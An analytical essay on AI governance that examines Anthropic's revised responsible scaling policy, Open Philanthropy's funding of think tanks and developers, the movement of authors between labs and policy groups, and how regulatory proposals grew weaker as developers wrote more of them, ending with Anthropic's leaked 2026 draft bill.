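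The October 2024 version also demoted autonomous replication, the capability that ARC Evals specialised in testing, from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint" that calls for further study. Painter had come to a similar view at METR, so the change should not be read as a developer discarding an outsider's concern. He told an audience in 2025 that he now worried more about models that could automate AI research, because once they could, nobody would be able to say how fast other dangers would arrive.

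Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 and by February was pushing for a complete revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then due for replacement, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky led the development of Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

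The main change to Anthropic's policy is that it separates what the company will do from what it thinks every developer should do. For each dangerous capability, it now lists two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

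Here is how the rules on stopping compare.

| | METR's text, 2023 | Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Stop until they are | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to stop; would "strongly consider" it |
| Rivals carry on regardless | May continue after other options fail, and must declare that scaling is no longer safe | May loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | Promises to delay only if clearly in the lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
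| Outside scrutiny | Opportunities for third-party critique | Publishes test results where possible | Publishes risk reports, with outside review required for highly capable models |

For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new one. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security near the top of RAND's five-level scale, enough to make theft by well-resourced attackers unlikely. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers. If it built such a model with weaker security than it recommends, METR's 2023 example would have required it to stop building more, but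 its present policy would not unless one of the two conditions about rivals applied.

In return, Anthropic must publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with goals it will grade itself on, and a risk report every three to six months that covers models used only inside the company. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Later amendments let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

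### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky argues that RSPs were meant to give companies a reason to hurry their safety work, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says they were never meant to make one company stop while others carried on, and he quotes METR's escape clause from 2023 as evidence.

He thinks the old policy did well at the first aim when the target was hard but reachable. Anthropic needed filters that would stop users tricking a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and this took work from teams across the company that had other priorities. He doubts it would have happened without a public goal and an officer responsible for it. Critics commenting on his post dispute how good the filters are. One estimated that getting past any model's safeguards takes about ten hours, but based this on a case about chemical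 weapons, which the announced protections did not cover. Someone who had worked on that case replied that getting past the biological filters took roughly 40 hours, after which they reported the flaw and Anthropic fixed it. A delay of that length would hinder an amateur more than an organised group.

The security targets for later levels were out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Anthropic points to RAND's finding that the highest security level RAND defines is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company turned the later levels into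 recommendations rather than make them easy to meet, which it thought would betray the policy's spirit.

The thresholds themselves were also a problem. METR and Anthropic had pictured a line that a model either crosses or doesn't. But Anthropic's models got good enough at biology that the company could no longer show the risk was low, and it couldn't show it was high either. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after it had paid for a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. He thinks a company that stopped in that situation would persuade nobody and look alarmist.

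His most interesting claim is that the promise to pause damaged Anthropic's honesty about risk. If admitting that a model had crossed a line would force the company to stop, everyone involved had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure. This problem is real and hard to see from outside a company, but any rule with consequences gives people a motive to say they are complying with it. The usual remedy is to have someone else check.

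Anthropic has so far promised outside review only for highly capable models, although it is trying out reviews earlier. Karnofsky says this is because suitable reviewers are scarce. Many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and might become major donors to the nonprofits that could review the company.

### The critics' answers

Most of the criticism under Karnofsky's post concerns what Anthropic had led people to believe. One critic wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. They had told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and dismissed him when he said the company could change them. He called the new version a meaningful breaking of a promise. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism because he had found his statements consistent over time.

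Hubinger replied that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that he had never said the text could not change. The critic compared this to a website promising never to share its users' messages, then changing its privacy policy a week later and sharing them. Hubinger also said that his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into law. Because that had become extremely unlikely, he thought people should put less weight on it.

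The documents mostly support the critics' account of Anthropic's policy and Karnofsky's account of METR's. METR's escape clause was broad, so a company that followed METR's text could have kept going in a race. Karnofsky also writes that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but the first version doesn't fit that description well. Its emergency clause was about an actor like a rogue state, and its footnote rejected rivals' models as an excuse. People who thought Anthropic had promised a pause were relying on what the company had told the British government. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

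The critics also have a good point that the problem was foreseeable. The same critic had told Anthropic's staff for years that no company could make its weights safe from a determined state, and says they brushed him off. Karnofsky had also doubted that a company could do this, at least if powerful AI came soon. He had supported ambitious targets in 2023 partly because he assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would push back on anything they couldn't. Anthropic adopted the targets instead. Each side seems to have relied on the other to check whether the plan was realistic, even though outsiders and the developer had worked on it closely together.

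A broader objection is that conditional promises have failed as a strategy. The critic argues that advocates put their best people on tests and thresholds when they should have campaigned for direct limits on AI development, and concludes that "if-then commitments are dead". This is an overstatement, since Anthropic kept its thresholds and installed the safeguards for the first of them. But so far there is little evidence that a company will stop because its policy requires it to. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading developer will pause for long on such grounds, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is consistent with his view.

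### After the designer joined the company

METR credits Christiano as the main designer of RSPs and Karnofsky with helping to develop, word and promote them, so it is a little misleading to say that the designer rewrote his own idea. But Karnofsky was one of the few people who could say what the outsiders had intended in 2023, and by 2026 he was doing so as an employee of the company whose obligations he was reducing.

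His new job probably isn't the whole explanation. METR's clause is good evidence that he opposed one-sided pauses before he joined Anthropic. He also learned things there that he could hardly have learned elsewhere, such as how the threat of a pause affects the people who assess a model. His judgement is harder to trust where the company's interests are directly at stake, for instance when he concludes that slowing down would not be a good idea for Anthropic on the merits. He is open about weighing safety against cost, and describes his aim as the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". If a METR employee had written that, readers would not have had to wonder whether the company's interests had shaped it.

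Most of the new parts of version 3.0 came from inside Anthropic. Risk reports grew out of a report on safeguards that the company wrote in May 2025, which Karnofsky worked on and found useful. The roadmap reflects his experience of which targets had motivated people at the company. The split between a company's own plans and its recommendations to others has a public precedent from October 2023, when a commenter under Hubinger's post proposed that each developer write separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an agreement with other labs or countries. There is no sign that Anthropic got the idea from him, but his comment came more than two years before the company adopted this structure.

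The link between dangerous capabilities and required safeguards still comes from the work of 2022 and 2023, and METR's share of the credit is no smaller because a former collaborator changed employers. METR deserves neither credit nor blame for the decision to make most of that link optional. A developer can reasonably cite the outside origin of RSPs as a reason to trust the thresholds in its policy, but not as a reason to trust what it will do on reaching them.

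GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic says much the same. But those laws mainly adopted the duty to publish a framework, and Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause. Of METR's five parts of an RSP, the response therefore depended most on a company's word, and Anthropic could withdraw most of it with its own board's approval.

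## Shared funders and shared careers

Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy before he worked on responsible scaling policies. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for much of the research on governing advanced AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has funded OpenAI and several of the think tanks whose staff wrote papers with developers, and some of those staff have since joined developers.

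### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation offered general support instead. Under the offer, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

The foundation was open about wanting influence. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", and it expected the money to matter less. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for alignment research and close study of future policy problems. The foundation also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees and GovAI's first home at the university.

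The foundation disclosed some personal relationships at the end of the announcement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis now run Anthropic. Amodei and Christiano had been colleagues and housemates five years before their conversation about scaling in late 2022.

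Few funders would have published this disclosure, and it shows why the relationships mattered. The foundation had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations most worth getting close to, relying largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of them worked at OpenAI, but the foundation did not say whether it had relied on those two or on others.

### Grants to the authors' employers

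Open Philanthropy gave far more to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, than it gave to OpenAI. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million in January 2019 to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, Good Ventures, lists another $38.9 million. The three grants total $101.9 million, consistent with CSET's statement that it received more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, mainly from Open Philanthropy.

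RAND, an older and much larger think tank, received six gifts for its work on AI and technology policy. Open Philanthropy gave the first, $5.5 million, in April 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million that October, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million the following April. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million in July 2024 and later another $6 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the last gift, $2.5 million in May 2025. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director, could spend all this money at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms.

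GovAI received less, but its staff helped write more of the joint papers. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, totaling $13.0 million. The two smallest rows of the table come from Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* and *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*, which reproduce the foundation's descriptions.

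| Recipient | Total | Dates | Link to the joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101.9 million | January 2019 to August 2021 | The July 2023 paper thanks Helen Toner, one of its founding staff |
| RAND, excluding biosecurity | $32.0 million | April 2023 to May 2025 | The July 2023 paper quotes Matheny on licensing |
| OpenAI | $30 million | March 2017 | Staff co-wrote the 2020 report and both 2023 papers |
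| GovAI | $13.0 million | 2020 to February 2025 | Staff co-wrote both 2023 papers |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation | $300,000 | July 2024 | Duncan Cass-Beggs co-wrote the July 2023 paper |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $265,000 | March 2022 | Christiano co-wrote the May 2023 paper; METR began there |

The total is about $177 million, but not all of it is relevant to who wrote what. Neither of the two 2023 papers lists CSET or RAND as an author's employer. Cass-Beggs's centre got its grant a year after he signed the July paper, so the money can't have paid for his part in it. The foundation's support for GovAI is the most relevant, because GovAI employed the July paper's lead author and, by its own account, had received most of its money from the foundation.

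Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, had a part in several of these relationships. He investigated the first grant to CSET and recommended the first gift to RAND, and by October 2023 he was also one of Anthropic's four board members. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks both Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for feedback, but it lists names alphabetically without affiliations, so a reader would not learn from the list that both men worked for GovAI's main funder.

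When it explained its 2019 grant to CSET, the foundation worried that heavy government involvement in AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might bring it about by drawing attention to the subject. Four years later, several people whose work it funded were arguing for licences. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds the field, and gave the research nonprofit Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch's *Funders* page.

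### From GovAI to the developers, and out again

GovAI grew out of a research group that Allan Dafoe started at Yale in 2016, before he moved to Oxford. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, GovAI named its staff, advisory board and affiliates. Comparing those names with the bylines of the later papers shows how much one network contributed to them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* has six lead authors, and five of them are in the announcement. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and Anton Korinek were on GovAI's staff, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe were affiliates. The sixth, Jess Whittlestone, has since become an affiliate. In all, the announcement includes nine of the paper's 24 authors. By July 2023, four of those nine listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as their employer, which is half of the eight authors who listed any developer. The May 2023 paper's first and last authors, Toby Shevlane and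 Dafoe, are also in the announcement.

The table shows where some of the authors worked before, during and after the joint papers. The last column comes mainly from GovAI's *Team* page, which lists the current jobs of its staff and affiliates.

| Author | Joint papers | Before | During | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | May 2023 | Director of GovAI | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
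| Toby Shevlane | May 2023 | Oxford; about to join GovAI | Google DeepMind | Chief executive of Mantic, a forecasting company |
| Jade Leung | May and July 2023 | Helped to found and lead GovAI | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Joslyn Barnhart | July 2023 | GovAI | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Cullen O'Keefe | July 2023 | GovAI affiliate | OpenAI | Institute for Law & AI |
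| Miles Brundage | 2020 and July 2023 | Oxford | OpenAI | Outside the labs since October 2024 |
| Markus Anderljung | May and July 2023 | GovAI | GovAI | GovAI |

Six of the seven worked at a developer when they signed, and four of those six have since left for a government, a start-up and nonprofit research, so people have moved out of the companies as well as into them. Leung's move may matter most for the public, because she is now a senior official at the government body that tests models made by OpenAI, her former employer, and she also advises the prime minister on AI.

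Counting authors by employer hides some of these relationships. In the May 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues list Dafoe under Google DeepMind and Ben Garfinkel under GovAI, so a count puts one with the developers and the other with the think tanks. But Garfinkel had succeeded Dafoe as GovAI's director, and Dafoe chaired GovAI's advisory board after he moved to DeepMind. At that stage the board could only make recommendations, though GovAI promised to follow them. It was due to become the board of trustees, with authority over Garfinkel, once GovAI was fully independent. Dafoe is no longer on GovAI's board but remains an affiliate.

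The evaluation nonprofits have similar histories. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before starting it inside Christiano's ARC, according to Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends where to donate. Ajeya Cotra sat on GovAI's first advisory board and now works at METR. Toner went from Open Philanthropy to CSET after a period in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. She is now CSET's interim head and sits on GovAI's board.

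### Politico's investigation and the replies

Three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the foundation's grants much more widely known. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, also had one, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI.

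American law has allowed nonprofits to pay for such fellows since 1970, and other organisations fund them too. But an ethics campaigner told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have an interest, and a former chair of the congressional ethics office's board called for full disclosure.

Some academics objected to the focus on human extinction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared it would distract legislators from biased systems, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also argued that only a few companies could meet licensing requirements, so licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial and personal links to Moskovitz or his foundation. In July, Jeremy Howard had made a similar argument about concentration.

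Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups in April 2023 and told them that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, which RAND's spokesman said was because the document wasn't final. The email shows that someone outside the AI companies was promoting licences in Congress a month before Sam Altman publicly asked the Senate for them. Nobody who dates ideas by publication would credit Alstott, because his proposal stayed private.

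The people and organisations named in the article disputed most of its implications. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, and let them work for a range of offices. His account is mostly persuasive, although a 2022 description of the fellowship said it would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes. The same description said the fellowship valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said funders had no control over their conclusions.

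Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, denied that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Moskovitz had helped fund Anthropic in a $124 million round in 2021. He promised to put any profit from that investment back into philanthropy.

Politico established that the foundation paid for many people in influential positions, but not that they changed a bill to suit a developer. One detail in the article counts against that suspicion. People funded by the foundation were recommending licensing, which Jack Clark publicly opposed in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark co-founded Anthropic, the foundation's backer's own AI company. Altman did favour licences at the time, but Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant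 and owned no shares in it.

Some later accounts turned Politico's story into one about industry lobbying. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) described Silicon Valley as trying to sway officials from the inside, and compared this effort with the $69 million that five technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in a 2024 letter to federal agencies. The foundation's wealth does come from Silicon Valley, but funding warnings about AI is different from lobbying for an AI company's products.

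The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also cited Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET to the White House in 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later supported those limits. He replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

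### Which way the influence ran

GovAI took no money from companies, and the philanthropists who funded it had earlier funded OpenAI. The usual complaint about think tanks, that an industry pays for them and gets the conclusions it wants, therefore doesn't describe the 2023 papers well. If money bought influence in 2017, it bought a foundation influence over a developer.

The foundation probably got some of what it paid for. Karnofsky had a vote at OpenAI, one of the two developers the foundation thought most important, and OpenAI staff later led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. But it's impossible to tell how much of that was because of him. OpenAI had chosen to hire people who worried about the same risks, and the foundation already saw OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, so Karnofsky may have been encouraging people to do what they would have done anyway.

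Developers also benefited, without having to fund a think tank. When DeepMind hired Dafoe, it got the founder of the best-known research group in the field, who stayed on as that group's adviser. DeepMind could then draw on outside experts who had trained with him or worked for him, and who could give a joint paper credibility that DeepMind's staff alone could not. Those experts, in turn, knew more about AI models because they had friends at DeepMind.

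GovAI still supplies developers with staff. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and accepted fewer than 100, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Graduates went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, as well as to governments and other think tanks. GovAI also gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks. A young researcher who hopes to work for one of these companies has a reason to criticise it gently, even if nobody asks for that.

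There is some evidence that GovAI's researchers resist this pressure. In 2025 they published an analysis that identified problems with company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model. The analysis criticized the companies GovAI advises, on a question that affects their profits. A stronger test would be whether GovAI ever recommends something that all the leading developers oppose.

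The foundation probably shapes the field more by choosing whom to fund than by changing people's minds. It wrote in 2019 that it backed Matheny partly because he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies, so it didn't have to persuade him. But when one funder chooses many of the people who can afford to work full-time on a subject, its interests determine which ideas get developed in detail and which remain spare-time projects. Raji told Politico that civil rights groups with other concerns about AI were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Her complaint holds even if everyone the foundation pays is sincere and independent.

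### Conflict rules and their gaps

The two main protections in GovAI's policy are declining donations from for-profit organisations and asking staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. Anyone with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI wrote this version of the policy while a larger charity, Effective Ventures, was still its legal sponsor, and it openly discussed Dafoe's two roles as a reason for care.

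The rule on donations stops a developer from paying GovAI directly, which is the most obvious danger, but it did not apply to Moskovitz, who gave money through a foundation while owning part of Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. This removed his personal interest but may have given the charity one, because a charity holding Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well.

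GovAI also said that it did not "currently" accept company donations. A think tank that might one day want a company's money has some reason to stay on good terms with that company now. A permanent ban would be better, and would cost GovAI little while philanthropists are willing to fund its work. Without company donations, GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before.

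The recusal rule covers GovAI's own decisions, such as whom to hire or fund. It was not designed for joint papers, in which people with a conflict of interest do the writing. It also does not cover a job that somebody hopes to get next year. Cooling-off periods like those Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors would slow the movement shown in the table, but they would also keep companies from hiring the outsiders most likely to take safety seriously. Listing each author's recent employers, pending job offers and main funders would be enough for most papers.

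METR does not accept donations from AI developers or their staff, and it promises to disclose any remaining conflicts when it publishes an assessment of a company. But some overlap is unavoidable in a small field. METR shares funders with GovAI, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and it takes money from the UK AI Security Institute, where Leung works.

### Money straight from OpenAI

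In August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients included the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and groups in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute are sharing a project on how AI will disrupt work.

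These grants are small, averaging about $71,000 in cash per project, and OpenAI named the recipients. The recipients are politically varied, so they are unlikely to all reach a conclusion that suits the company. But OpenAI chose the subject, which was how to spread AI's benefits and help society adapt. A think tank that wanted to study whether the government should be able to stop OpenAI from training a model would have needed another funder. Open Philanthropy also chooses its subjects, but it doesn't sell AI.

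OpenAI had been much less transparent earlier in the year, when it backed a California bill called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. The bill would require AI companies to check users' ages and add protections for people under 18. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed it as a compromise after promoting rival ballot measures. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety groups to support the bill, without mentioning OpenAI in its messages or on its website.

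In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was funding the entire coalition. Gizmodo repeated the finding in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* and noted that Altman also heads a company that sells age verification. Some groups had lent their names without knowing who was behind the campaign, and one nonprofit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo by publication.

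The names attached to the coalition's proposal made it look like the work of parents and charities, whereas the 2023 papers listed their authors' employers. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the bill, ten times the cash it gave to all 14 think-tank projects.

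## What changed when developers took part

Shared funders, shared staff and joint authorship gave developers many chances to influence what outsiders wrote. Comparing texts written with and without developers is one way to find out whether they changed the proposals. Three texts overlap enough to compare. Outsiders wrote a policy brief without developers in April 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* that July with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill by itself and circulated it privately until Politico published it on 16 October.

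The proposals' demands mostly get weaker as developers write more of the text, but showing that the developers are the reason is much harder.

### An outside brief, a joint paper and a company's bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Three weeks later, its brief *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) advised governments on what to do in the meantime. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, listed the brief's seven recommendations: compulsory third-party audits and certification, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaked models, more money for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content.

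The recommendation on computing power was the most demanding. Governments would let a company use large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, which is close to requiring approval before training. For the national agencies, the institute recommended a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek that would let an agency order impact assessments and act on the risks they revealed. Three months later, Korinek was a corresponding author of the joint paper. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The brief therefore counts as outside work if judged by who wrote it, but not if judged by ties to developers.

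Anthropic's bill grew out of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the company published in June 2026 and which summarises a framework for governing the most powerful models. Anthropic wanted the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, beyond anything in current law or in the bills then before Congress. It proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, rising with repeated violations. Developers would have to hire at least one "qualified" independent evaluator, and governments would help set the standards for evaluators. Anthropic also proposed that Congress override state law only by passing a law at least as strong as the framework.

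The bill that Anthropic then showed to congressional offices was narrower. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make the case itself. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The company under evaluation could pay them if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

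| | Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Joint paper, July 2023 | Anthropic alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Large-scale computing power only after a risk assessment | Licences, if milder measures look inadequate | None |
| Evaluators | Compulsory audits and certification for certain systems | Outside experts check models; who qualifies is left open | Compulsory, but registration is enough and no licence is needed |
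| Power to block a model | National agency with enforcement powers | Regulator could shut offenders out of the market | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Penalties | Liability for harm | Fines and public naming | Fines tied to global revenue (June framework) |
| State law | Not addressed | Leaves open which authority regulates | Overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

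The row on prior approval fits the suspicion about developers best. Outsiders asked for prior approval, the mixed group made it conditional, and the company left it out. But the mixed group developed the idea in more detail than the institute had. Penalties show no clear trend, and fines that grow with global revenue could hurt a large company more than the unspecified fines in the joint paper.

The joint paper of July 2023 also covered fewer subjects. Liability and AI-generated content were two of the institute's seven recommendations, and neither is among the joint paper's three "building blocks". Industry may have set the agenda, or the narrower scope may simply follow from the choice to write about frontier models.

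### The backlash and the promised revision

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

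The provisions on blocking models drew more anger. A court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

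Hashim also complained that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden as well, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. He did credit Anthropic with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act in areas that developers know well, including provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

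The draft fell short of Anthropic's own June framework in at least two places. Anthropic had wanted governments to help set standards for evaluators, but the draft let no one set them. Anthropic had also accepted overriding state law only if the federal law was strong, and the draft's critics thought this one was plainly too weak. Comparing these two documents gives better evidence than comparing Anthropic with the Future of Life Institute, because the company, subject and year are the same.

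Anthropic had a recent reason to fear the government. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico report, sweeping export controls had shut down two of the company's most advanced models that summer, after a flurry of phone calls between officials and executives. Hashim thought the bill was clearly the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. That seems right, and it makes the case for requiring a court order stronger than the critics allowed. But an outsider with the same fear could have let the government block first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted.

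Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on social media, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. He promised to revise the wording on state law to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Anthropic had copied its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

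He conceded less on blocking. He defended a meaningful standard of proof but accepted that it couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also said the bill would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with the draft's ban on suspension by any other "department, agency, or officer", unless the ban has exceptions.

In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a post translated in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that its override of state law was too broad. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum for the states.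 A leak gave outsiders the chance to influence the proposal, and if Anthropic keeps these promises, they will have changed it a good deal.

### Differences of date and purpose

No state had a law on frontier AI in April 2023, so the outsiders had nothing to override, and their silence on the subject doesn't show whether they would have supported doing so. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws that Anthropic's draft would have displaced. The outsiders and the joint authors were also writing about models much weaker than those of 2026, which makes it harder to justify Anthropic's draft being the mildest.

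The three texts also served different purposes. The institute listed what it wanted, and the joint authors set out options that people with different views could all sign. Anthropic offered legislators a bill that some might sponsor. Cimino said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any law that didn't constrain regulation by either the states or the federal government. A company that asks for what it thinks it can get will look less ambitious than a campaigner who asks for what is needed, even if they agree about the danger.

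A model bill from outsiders would be a fairer comparison, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote one in 2024. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* lists its provisions, which include a new federal agency for frontier systems, monitoring of AI hardware, emergency powers, and civil and criminal liability. So the gap in strictness remains when outsiders also write in legal form. But this is only one bill, by a group that existed to campaign for strict rules, and outsiders who disagreed with the group wrote different ones.

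A proposal to replace state AI rules with national ones is no sign that a developer helped write it, because outsiders and legislators have asked for the same thing. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, drafted a statute that would reserve rules on developers for the federal government to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules. Members of Congress proposed the Great American AI Act, which would also override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

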